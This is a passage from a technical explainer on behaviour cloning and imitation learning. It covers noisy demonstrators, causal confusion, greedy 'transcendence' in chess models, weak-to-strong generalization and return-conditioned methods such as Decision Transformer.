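The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its system steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it faces. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth clone that imitates well will destabilise one of them. This limit applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, if it produces a smooth policy of this kind.

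Other kinds of policy can avoid the failure in this construction. Examples are action chunking, in which the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and executes all of it before observing again, and diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the situation. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. However, applying no control eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

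Ordinary cloning has only limited compounding error if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded episodes cover a wide enough range of possible situations. If the system is unstable without the expert and the data lack this coverage, there are some tasks on which every method that cannot interact with the environment or the expert fails.

### Learning a clean policy from noisy recordings

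Sriraman and colleagues study a demonstrator who has a good policy but does not always follow it:

π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν

Here π* is the clean policy, ν is the distribution of slips, and η is the share of steps on which actions come from ν. Demonstrator B from the 20-step task, who slips on 10% of steps, is an example. A faithful clone would only match B, but Sriraman and colleagues set the harder goal of matching π*.

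This is easy in the original 20-step task because a slip leaves the later steps unchanged. About nine in ten recordings show the right action at any given step, so a learner only needs to pick the most common one. It becomes difficult when a slip takes the demonstrator somewhere else. Suppose any slip in a 100-step corridor leads into a side room with nothing to learn, and two candidate clean policies differ only at the last step. With η = 0.1, about one recording in 33,900 reaches that step. About one in 37,600 has no slips at all, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.0000266.

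The formal theorem puts the same exponential factor into the bound on D, now measured between the clone and the clean policy:

D ≲ (1 + ηκ) (1 − η)^−(T+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. κ is an upper limit on the ratio of an action's probability under slips to its probability under the policies being compared, counting only actions that those policies sometimes take. It equals 1 when the policies are deterministic. At η = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 10 for 20 steps, 46,500 for 100 steps and 1.75 billion for 200 steps. The bound also assumes that the learner knows the slip rate and distribution and corrects for both, which ordinary cloning does not do.

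A better offline method cannot remove the problem. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, any method using only the recordings needs at least on the order of ηκ / [(1 − η)^(T+1) d] episodes to bring D down to a small target d. These tasks are worst cases built much like the corridor, and a task in which people quickly recover from their slips could be far easier.

Querying the noisy expert on the learner's own states changes the outcome because the expert's slips then affect only the labels. In the corridor, the learner walks to the last step by itself and asks the expert what to do there. A wrong answer doesn't push the learner into a side room, and a few more queries will reveal the usual answer. The paper's general algorithm, NAIL, needs on the order of T² log |Π| / [d² (1 − η)²] rounds. In each round, the learner performs one episode and the expert labels every step. The number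 of rounds grows with the square of the episode length T instead of exponentially.

NAIL also requires the slip rate and distribution as inputs. When the clean policy is deterministic, a second algorithm requires neither, and its number of rounds does not explicitly depend on length. It works if the slip rate is at most α, no action makes up more than a share ρ of the slips, and α(1 + ρ) < 1. These conditions guarantee that the right action is more probable than any single wrong one, so they rule out shared mistakes.

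Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models with a variant of on-policy distillation, a method that trains a student on a teacher's answers to the student's own partial outputs. The student normally samples each token, a small unit of text. In their variant, it always picks the most probable next token, and the teacher gives feedback on the resulting text at each step.

The first test was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing down each running total. At each total, the noisy teacher had a 20% chance of picking a random digit, and after its first error, all its later digits were random. Both versions of the new method reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful, even after three million recordings or queries.

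About 8,800 of the three million noisy recordings (0.29%) contained no error, whereas the clean teacher had needed about 160,000 error-free examples to reach perfect accuracy. Recordings that went wrong late could still teach the early totals, but few showed how to finish correctly. Standard on-policy distillation failed for a different reason. The teacher also gave random answers once the student had made an error, and a student that samples its tokens makes many errors early in training. Asking the expert about the learner's own states therefore helps only if the expert can still give useful advice in those states.

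This noise was deliberately severe. With shorter sums or fewer errors, cloning sometimes worked better from slightly noisy recordings than from clean ones, possibly because the noisy recordings included some unusual situations. Sriraman and colleagues connect this finding to DART, an earlier method that adds noise while an expert demonstrates so that the recordings include recoveries.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which makes improbable tokens much more likely. Its accuracy fell from 59.9% to zero, often because it produced strings of meaningless characters. With the teacher at temperature 1, every method that used the student's own outputs beat cloning by a wide margin, and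 the best reached about 40% accuracy.

With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation lowered the student's score from 9.1% before training to 0%. One version of the new method, which has the teacher score tokens the student proposes, still improved on the original student. The evidence for the other version, which trains the student to predict the teacher's tokens, is unclear. An appendix reports that it also improved on the original student, but the main text describes only the first version as effective.

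Neither test strictly checks the theorem, because high-temperature sampling is not a fixed mixture of clean actions and slips, and the smaller student may not be able to represent the teacher's policy. The cloned students failed to recover the clean policy behind the noise, but they did about as badly as their noisy teachers, not worse.

### When the clone attends to the wrong cause

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that giving a clone more information can make it perform worse. In their best-known example, a driver brakes for pedestrians, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on.

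Suppose the driver brakes for 20 steps in a row once every 200 steps, and the light shows whether the driver was braking at the previous step. A clone that uses this shortcut, braking only when the light is on, matches the recordings on 99% of steps. It misses only the first step of braking and the first step after braking ends. But when the clone drives, it never stops for anyone, because the light cannot come on until it brakes.

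With unlimited data, a model that recognised every pedestrian would not need the light, but in practice the light may be much easier to read than the road. The same problem can affect clones that receive their own past actions as input. That history can help a robot remember a hidden object, but it can also make the robot more likely to repeat its actions. The Super Mario controllers received their last six actions as inputs, which may have helped keep them stuck against obstacles, although Ross and colleagues attribute the problem to the missing recordings.

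De Haan and colleagues proposed testing candidate policies in the environment or querying the expert to find out which inputs matter. DAgger can also break the false connection between the brake light and braking, because the expert still labels the situation "brake" when the clone drives towards a pedestrian with the light off.

### When the demonstrator knows more than the clone

A sequence model tends to treat its own actions as evidence, which becomes harmful when the demonstrator knew something the clone cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* describes this failure, known as self-delusion. For example, a door might have two keys, only one of which fits. The lock is stiff, so even the right key works on only half of the turns. The demonstrator knows which key fits, picks it up and keeps turning until the door opens. With a limit of 20 turns, they almost always succeed.

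A clone sees everything except which key fits. The left key was right in half of the recordings, so the clone starts by choosing at random. Suppose it picks the left key and three turns fail. In every recording that begins this way, the left key was the right one and the demonstrator turned it again. The clone therefore keeps turning it, no matter how often it fails. It opens the door only half the time, and neither more recordings nor a more accurate model will help.

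The clone's choice was really a coin toss, so it says nothing about which key fits. The failed turns do. By Bayes' rule, after k failures the probability that the left key fits is

(½)ᵏ / [(½)ᵏ + 1] = 1 / (2ᵏ + 1)

This is 1/3 after one failure and 1/9 after three. A policy that alternated between the keys would fail to open the door within 20 turns only once in 1,024 attempts.

*Shaking the foundations* proposes training the model on expert labels of the clone's own attempts, so that it learns from the results of its actions without treating the actions themselves as clues. If the clone picks a key at random and the left key fails three times, the expert names the left key in one out of nine such cases. A model trained on these labels learns the correct probabilities.

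Another approach is to hide the extra information from the demonstrator. Someone who doesn't know which key fits will try both, and a clone can learn from the recording when to switch. Zisselman and colleagues call this blindfolding, and tested it with people steering a robot arm to insert pegs into holes. Software masked the shape of the hole in the operators' video, but the recordings used for training still showed it. The operators had to search for the right position and angle, so their demonstrations were longer. In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the operators' images instead of a mask. All the clones below were trained only on square and star-shaped pegs.

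| Operators' view | Operators' success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full view | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Mild noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Severe noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Clones of the fully informed operators did worse than the operators, even on shapes the clones had trained on. Masking the hole closed most of that gap and helped much more on new shapes. Too much noise removed most of the benefit, partly because the operators began to fail.

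The longer recordings do not seem to be the whole explanation. In a maze game, people who could see only their immediate surroundings took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for people who saw the whole maze. The clone trained on people who saw the whole maze still did poorly on new mazes when the researchers gave it more than twice as many episodes to equalise the total number of steps.

Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a clone falls short of the best policy on new tasks. One term grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I measures how much information about the particular task the demonstrator uses. Halving I reduces that term as much as doubling m. The bound has a separate term for the demonstrator's own mistakes, so hiding task information from demonstrators can cancel the gain if it makes them fail.

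These experiments measured performance on new tasks and did not test for self-delusion. The peg-inserting clone could see the hole, unlike the clone in the key example. In both cases, the demonstrator went straight to the answer, so the demonstrations never showed how to search for it.

### Averaging incompatible strategies

The earlier example of operators who pass an obstacle on different sides shows how a clone can fail even though nobody made a mistake. Suppose 60 of 100 recordings show a robot steering 30° to the left, and 40 show it steering 30° to the right. A model that outputs one number and trains on squared error will learn the average,

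0.6 × (−30°) + 0.4 × 30° = −6°

which is almost straight ahead. If the robot has to turn at least 20° to clear the obstacle, the clone hits it every time, although no demonstrator ever did. More recordings in the same proportions would only make the model more certain of the average.

Letting the model output a bell curve instead of a single number does not solve this. The curve that best fits these recordings is centred on −6° with a standard deviation of 29°. Its most probable action causes a collision, as do about half of the actions sampled from it. Memory does not help with the first turn either, because nothing earlier in the episode shows which way to go.

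The model must be able to give high probability to two separate actions and low probability to those between them. It can do this by dividing the steering range into intervals and predicting a probability for each, or by using a mixture of several bell curves, with one for each route. Diffusion policies and related flow models can also turn left on one occasion and right on another. All of these methods still need enough data and a good fit, and averaging several of their sampled actions will bring the collision back.

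Even a model of this kind may switch sides partway if it has no memory. Action chunking reduces this risk because the robot carries out several steps of one plan before choosing again.

Developers often say they use diffusion policies and action chunking to represent several strategies. Simchowitz and colleagues found that both can also reduce compounding error when there is a single expert who always acts the same way in a given situation. An improvement after switching a robot to a diffusion policy therefore does not prove that its demonstrators used incompatible strategies, though they may have.

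## How a clone can do better than its best demonstrator

A faithful clone that samples its actions earns at most what its best demonstrator earns on the same task, but a clone does not have to sample. It can instead make the greedy choice, which means always taking the action with the highest predicted probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that this change alone can lead to what they call transcendence:

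R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

Here R is the expected reward, f̂ is the clone's policy, and fᵢ is demonstrator i's policy, so the clone must earn a higher expected reward than every demonstrator. Neither the training nor the greedy choice uses information about rewards.

### Greedy choice as a vote

Suppose 100 people each record what they do in the same situation. If 45 turn left, 30 turn right and 25 stop, a faithful clone gives these actions probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the clone is greedy, meaning it always chooses the most probable action, it is in effect taking a vote. An action can win with less than half the votes if the rest are divided. People who record more get more votes, and people who act inconsistently split theirs between actions.

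Sampling at a low temperature comes close to always picking the most probable action, as a greedy clone does. At temperature τ, a model usually picks each action with a chance proportional to q(a)^(1/τ), where q(a) is its predicted probability. At τ = 1, the clone samples from its predictions unchanged. At τ = 0.1, the ratio between any two actions' probabilities is raised to the tenth power, so an action half as probable as the favourite becomes 1/1,024 as probable. As τ approaches zero, the chance of picking the favourite approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit. They prove that if the greedy clone beats every demonstrator, so does a clone that samples at any low enough temperature.

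In the 20-step task, A takes the right action 98% of the time at each step and B 90%, so the right action is the most common one in any mixture of their demonstrations. The greedy clone always takes the most common action, so it succeeds in 100% of episodes, compared with 66.8% for A. A greedy clone of B alone would also succeed every time, although B succeeds in only 12.2% of episodes, because B still takes the right action most often at each step. The same is true of a demonstrator who picks at random among four actions 90% of the time and otherwise acts correctly, since they take the right action 32.5% of the time and each wrong one 22.5%.

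A clone that picks the most common action can also choose correctly when no demonstrator usually does. Suppose that at one step demonstrator A makes a particular mistake 60% of the time, B makes a different one 60% of the time, and both otherwise act correctly. With equal numbers of recordings from each, the right action makes up 40% of the data for that step and each mistake makes up 30%.

A clone that reads the history can lose this advantage. After nine correct actions in a row, it puts a weight of 68% on A. If the next step is the one with the two mistakes, A's mistake gets a probability of 41%, just above that of the right action. The greedy clone then makes A's mistake, because its earlier correct actions have shifted weight from B to A.

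### A mistake that most demonstrators share

Suppose that at one of the 20 steps, A and B both take the same wrong action 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With the other 19 steps unchanged, A succeeds in 0.98¹⁹ × 0.4 = 27.2% of episodes and B in 5.4%.

| Policy | Original task | One shared mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator A | 66.8% | 27.2% |
| Demonstrator B | 12.2% | 5.4% |
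| Clone with memory, sampled | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Clone without memory, sampled | 29.0% | 12.3% |
| Clone without memory, temperature 0.5 | 97.3% | 30.0% |
| Greedy clone | 100% | 0% |

The sampled clone with memory again matches the demonstrators' average. The greedy clone always fails, because it always copies the most common action, and the demonstrators made the mistake 60% of the time. More recordings from A and B wouldn't help, because the mistake would still be the most common action.

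An intermediate temperature does better here than either extreme. At 0.5, the clone makes almost no slips but still takes the right action at the changed step 31% of the time, which is enough to beat A. This calculation assumes that slips are split equally among the three wrong actions. Someone with only the recordings could not tell that 0.5 is a good setting, and would need trials with a measure of success to find it.

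Sampling also helps if failures have minor consequences. A sampled clone that succeeds 16.3% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, while the greedy clone would fail all ten.

### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on transformers with 50 million parameters that learned chess from game records, drawn from about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. The models predicted the next character of each record without access to the board or the players' ratings.

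Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, losing a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Another passage in the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1450, which would still mean an expected score of about 93% against a player rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating.

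To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played at near-zero temperature by the model trained on the weakest players. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The chance averaged 37.80% after the alternatives and 39.95% after the moves played, a gain of 2.15 percentage points. They report that the gain was concentrated in a few positions, in some of which it exceeded five points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. The model made about 38 moves per game, so avoiding a few blunders could decide the result.

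The near-greedy model matched Stockfish's first choice on only 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. Low temperature may beat high temperature partly because it suppresses the model's own errors, since an imperfect model gives some probability to bad or illegal moves that no player made. But suppressing those errors would not by itself raise a model 450 points above its demonstrators.

### Does diversity explain the model that failed?

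Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, while a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. If stronger players share more of their mistakes, voting would help less. To measure diversity, the researchers calculated how evenly players spread their choices in each position:

H = −Σ q(a) log₂ q(a) / log₂ (number of legal moves)

H measures the diversity of moves played in a position. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. As predicted, the average H over roughly 3,000 common positions in each data set fell as the rating limit rose.

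This is only weak support for the explanation. The measure covers positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mostly openings and some endgames, and may miss the positions that decide games. It also counts disagreement among good moves, but the vote depends on whether the wrong moves are scattered. A simpler explanation is that all three models reached the limit of what a network of their size could learn about chess without being given the board position. This would account for their similar ratings, and training a larger model on the same players' games would test it.

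A small simulation varied diversity more directly. Five artificial experts each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort random points into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This supports the mechanism, but the distortions were independent of one another, and human chess players' mistakes may not be.

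Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this result shows that low temperature helps but does not show transcendence. They add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond its experts.

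### How many votes the clone needs

Zhang and colleagues' result assumes unlimited data and slips that do not affect later situations. When data is finite and slips do affect later situations, the recordings may contain very few examples of some situations. This may explain the apparent conflict with Sriraman and colleagues' proof that recovering a clean policy from a noisy expert's recordings can take exponentially many episodes.

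Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of votes that is enough. Let Δ be the right action's probability minus that of its strongest rival. After N independent votes, the chance that the rival has at least as many votes as the right action is at most exp(−NΔ²/2), so about 9.2/Δ² votes are enough to keep this chance below 1%. If the demonstrators take the right action 90% of the time and one rival 10%, then Δ = 0.8 and 15 votes are enough. For the mostly random demonstrator above, the probabilities are 32.5% and 22.5%, so Δ = 0.1 and about 920 votes are enough.

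In the 20-step task, every recording supplies a vote at every step. In the 100-step corridor from the previous section, slips lead into side rooms, and so few recordings reach the last step that collecting 15 votes there would take about half a million recordings. The greedy clone avoids slips, so it reaches the end of the corridor, where it has the fewest votes.

Sriraman and colleagues' experiment on word problems fits this account. Raising the teacher's temperature does not change which token is most probable after a given piece of text, so a perfect student with unlimited data could remove all the noise by always choosing the most probable token. The cloned students still scored zero when they chose tokens this way, probably in part because the noisy teacher's text contained few examples of how to continue a sensible solution.

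In chess, most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the models usually can't take a vote among players who faced the same position. They must instead combine evidence from different positions, which works only if the positions they treat as similar call for similar moves. Zhang and colleagues mapped one model's internal representations and found that positions with similar winning chances tend to lie together. This suggests the model learned something useful about positions, but it doesn't test whether the model combined evidence from the right ones.

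### Experts with different knowledge

Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill denoising" for improvement through voting, and describe two other ways a model can outperform its experts. In skill selection, the model follows different experts on different subjects. In skill generalisation, it combines the experts' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could answer.

They tested all three routes on a network of about 54,500 facts linking 25,000 entities, which had fictional names so that a pretrained model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with their own version of the facts, wrote paragraphs about the entities. A language model trained on these paragraphs then had to complete statements of the true facts.

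For skill denoising, the researchers gave each expert a random selection of true facts and replaced the rest with independently chosen false ones. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model was more than 80% accurate if it chose greedily, always giving its most likely answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the others were split among many wrong answers. When the model sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

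Skill selection can work without greedy choice, provided that experts contribute more where they are better. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence under ordinary sampling requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is each expert's expected reward in a situation, g is their share of the recordings there, and E averages over the test situations. Take the two operators who each succeed 90% of the time at either laundry or coffee and 10% at the other. If each supplies 90% of the recordings of their better chore, a sampled clone succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time at both, while each operator averages 50%.

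The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one operator succeeds 90% of the time at both chores, the other succeeds 50% of the time, and the better one supplies 80% of the recordings, the expression is positive. But the clone succeeds only 82% of the time, less often than the better operator.

A clone that always chooses its most probable action can avoid a shared mistake if the demonstrators who know better supply most of the relevant data. If nine out of ten demonstrators always make the same mistake and the tenth never does, the tenth must record more of that data than the other nine combined.

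In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all facts and wrote more often about areas they knew well. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own areas. The paper presents selection as an answer to shared misconceptions, but the experts' false beliefs appear to have been random here as well. If so, the model may have been accurate partly because scattered errors were outvoted.

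Skill generalisation was harder. A typical question was which award the screenwriter of a fictional work had received. One expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew about the award. These experts made no errors. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the individual facts, plus 80,000 examples of two-part questions that a single expert could answer.

| Method | Accuracy on questions no expert could answer |
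| --- | --- |
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right type | 20% |
| Answering directly | 34% |
| Answering directly, with training facts in varied wording | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate entity first | over 60% |

The model could recall almost all the individual facts, so its main difficulty was combining them. Naming the screenwriter first makes the problem easier, because each remaining step requires a fact that some expert knew.

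Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner biased towards simple solutions will combine facts once that takes less storage than memorising every two-part answer. Storing 54,500 facts already takes fewer entries than storing 80,000 answers, so by this argument the result should be much better than 34%, unless combining facts itself takes a lot of storage. The bias towards simplicity in real training must be weaker than the argument assumes, or work differently.

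### Students that know more than their teachers

A clone may also have learned about the task before it sees any demonstrations. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by training strong pretrained language models on answers from weaker ones. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

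If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap between their teacher and the same student model trained on correct labels. With the weakest teacher they recovered only about a quarter, but adding a training term that rewarded students for confidence in their own answers, even when those contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student.

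Burns and colleagues argue that the student improves on its teacher because the labels draw out knowledge it already has, and because the teacher's particular errors can be hard to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of those errors. More data makes a vote more reliable, but it can make a student of a weak teacher worse. With unlimited training data, they point out, the student would imitate its teacher perfectly and so would not improve on it. Even in their limited training, stopping each language-task student at its best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required the correct answers.

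The students had also learned from text by people who could do many of these tasks well. They outperformed their immediate teachers, but not necessarily everyone whose work they were trained on. Each test involved a single decision, such as a label or the first move of a puzzle, so the results don't show how well the effect would hold over a long episode.

Later work has mostly studied what stops a student from absorbing its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into greater student capacity, different regularisation (limits on how closely a model fits its data) and early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels, and finds that the weak teacher must be accurate and well calibrated.

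The possible gains are large in simplified models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions in which a two-layer student network's error shrinks as the square of its teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 would then mean a student error of 0.0001. The paper also identifies conditions in which the student does not improve on the teacher. In a related setting, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall at the best possible rate even when its teacher's error does not fall with more data.

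*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) considers a student that can represent only certain patterns. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. It beats the teacher if the filtered part is larger than the error the student would make even with correct labels. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its student will do. In one of the paper's examples, two teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one teacher and 6 with the other.

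Comparing several teachers does not reveal an error they all share. If every teacher's answer is too high by the same amount, the labels are the same as they would be if the true answers were higher by that amount and the teachers did not share the error. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical labels in which training on the same teacher reduces the squared error by 3 in one and increases it by 1 in the other. No method can tell these cases apart without some correct answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses such answers to train a network that predicts, from the teacher's internal activations, which of its labels are right. The student then trains only on the most trusted labels, and the paper calls the results "near-lossless".

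## What conditioning on a high return computes

A greedy clone copies any mistake that most demonstrators share, because the recorded actions alone don't show that it is a mistake. If the episodes that succeed are the ones without the mistake, a model can learn from recorded rewards which action to prefer. A return-conditioned model still learns by predicting recorded actions, but it also receives the return that followed each one.

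### The procedure

Suppose the 20-step task gives one point for every right action, instead of a single point for a perfect episode. Data preparation starts by labelling each recorded action with its return-to-go, the total reward from that action onward. In an episode with 18 right actions, the first action gets the label 18. If that action was right, the second gets the label 17.

Training then maximises

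Σ log π(a | s, R)

where s is the situation, which may include the history, and R is the return-to-go. This is the behaviour-cloning objective with one more input.

To use the model, we choose a target return, such as 20. The model outputs an action, the environment gives a reward, and we subtract that reward from the target before the model outputs the next action. After one right action, the target is 19 with 19 steps left.

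The model learns how the demonstrators acted in episodes with each return, and the user specifies the return they want. Training does not label 20 points as better than 12. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as a family of policies, one for each target return. If A and B share a mistake at one step, as in the previous section, an ideal sequence model conditioned on a return of 19 points will make exactly one mistake per episode, and in 69% of episodes it will be the shared one.

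Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the approach in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). In a companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues tested it by training agents on commands that specify how much reward to collect and how many steps to take. The approach is called "upside-down" because it predicts an action from a return, whereas conventional methods often predict the return from an action.

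When there are few possible situations, the function can be a table of counts. The probability of an action is the fraction of recorded stretches that began with it, out of all those that started in a given situation, lasted a given time and earned a given reward. Most exact combinations of situation, time and reward never occur in realistic data, so a neural network has to generalise from similar ones.

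Srivastava and colleagues' agents collected their own data. They began with random actions, kept their best episodes for training, and were then told to match or somewhat exceed the best returns. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead trained on a fixed set of recordings in *Decision Transformer*. Their transformer takes the most recent steps, each given as a return-to-go, a state and an action, and predicts the next action.

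In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) replaced the transformer with a small feedforward network that takes only the current state and the desired outcome as input. The outcome can be a return, expressed as average reward over the remaining steps, or a goal such as a location in a maze. On simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 points is an expert's score, their return-conditioned network averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for Decision Transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes this as a sign that return conditioning, not the transformer, accounts for the performance.

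That conclusion doesn't hold for Atari games. When Chen and colleagues cut Decision Transformer's context to a single step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest that a longer context helps the model identify which policy produced the recorded actions.

### What Bayes' rule gives

With unlimited data, a return-conditioned model learns how often the demonstrators took each action on the recorded steps that have a given return-to-go. Let β(a | s) be the demonstrators' combined policy. The probability that they take action a in situation s and then collect return R is β(a | s) P(R | s, a). Dividing by the overall probability of R gives

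π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) uses this formula to analyse the method. The fraction multiplies the probability that the demonstrators' policy gives each action. It is above 1 for actions that make the target return more likely than it usually is from that situation, and below 1 for actions that make it less likely. An action the demonstrators never took keeps a probability of zero, whatever the target.

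P(R | s, a) is also the chance of reaching the target return if the demonstrators make all the later decisions, with their usual flaws. This probability is low for a good first move if they nearly always waste it.

At the step with the shared mistake, A and B take the right action only 40% of the time. Let p be the chance that the other 19 steps all go right. In the pass-or-fail version of the task, an episode succeeds with probability p after the right action and never after the wrong one, so the overall chance of success is 0.4p. The formula therefore gives the wrong action a multiplier of zero and the right action a multiplier of p / (0.4p) = 2.5, which raises the right action's probability from 40% to 100%.

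The same thing happens at the other steps, because every successful episode contains only right actions. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore succeeds every time.

| Policy | Original task | One shared mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone with memory, sampled | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Greedy clone | 100% | 0% |
| Conditioned on success | 100% | 100% |

Greedy choice selects the most common action, while conditioning on a high return favours actions that appear in successful episodes. Conditioning is useful here because 16.3% of the recorded episodes succeed. If A and B had made the shared mistake every time, there would be no successes to learn from. Conditioning also requires a record of which episodes succeeded, which the greedy clone doesn't need.

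### How much conditioning can improve a policy

In the 20-step task, conditioning on success removes every mistake because a single one is always fatal. The gain is smaller when wrong actions sometimes succeed too. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculated its size for tasks that end in success or failure. Let Q(a) be the demonstrators' chance of success after action a in some situation, and let V be their average chance there. Conditioning changes the probability of each action from β(a) to β(a) Q(a) / V. If the demonstrators then make all the later decisions, the new chance of success is

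Σ β(a) Q(a)² / V

The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, V², so this is at least V. Russo proves that the guarantee also holds when the conditioned policy makes all the decisions. Exact conditioning on success therefore cannot lower the success rate, even if chance plays a part, but the guarantee does not cover an imperfectly trained model.

The relative gain from changing one decision equals the variance of Q(a) divided by V². At the step with the shared mistake, this is 1.5, which matches the rise from 0.4p to p. In Russo's example, a demonstrator chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, whereas always choosing the second option would give 50.5%. Russo calls the method conservative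 because it barely changes the policy when the actions have similar success rates.

One remedy is to collect new episodes with the improved policy, condition on success again, and keep repeating this. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, repeated exact updates converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better option by 0.505/0.495 ≈ 1.02, so raising its probability to 99% takes 230 rounds, while a model trained once on a fixed set of recordings goes through only one.

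### Cloning only the best episodes

A simpler way to use recorded rewards is to discard the poor episodes and clone the rest. In a pass-or-fail task with unlimited data, this gives the same policy as conditioning on success, because the successful episodes are exactly those with a return of 1. When returns are graded, filtering keeps only the episodes above a cut-off and produces one policy, while conditioning uses all the data and lets the user request different returns later.

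Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with behaviour cloning on the best episodes. The first row below gives the average score across eight data sets from simulated robot tasks, where an expert scores 100. The second row is for a game in which the agent must pick up a key, pass through an empty room and then reach a door. Its training data came from random play, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. The Atari models trained on 1% of a large set of recordings.

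| Task | Decision Transformer | Clone of best episodes | Clone of all episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot tasks | 54.9 | 56.7 | 39.6 |
| Key and door, 1,000 episodes | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |

The filtered clones trained on the top 10% of the data, except in the key-and-door game, where they trained only on successful episodes. The robot averages here are calculated from the individual scores, which do not match the paper's average of 56.1 for Decision Transformer.

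Where data was plentiful, filtering worked about as well as conditioning. In the key-and-door game, both methods learned a good policy from about 31 successes among 1,000 random episodes. On Atari, the top 10% of an already small data set was too little to learn from, and clones trained on it did much worse than clones trained on the full set.

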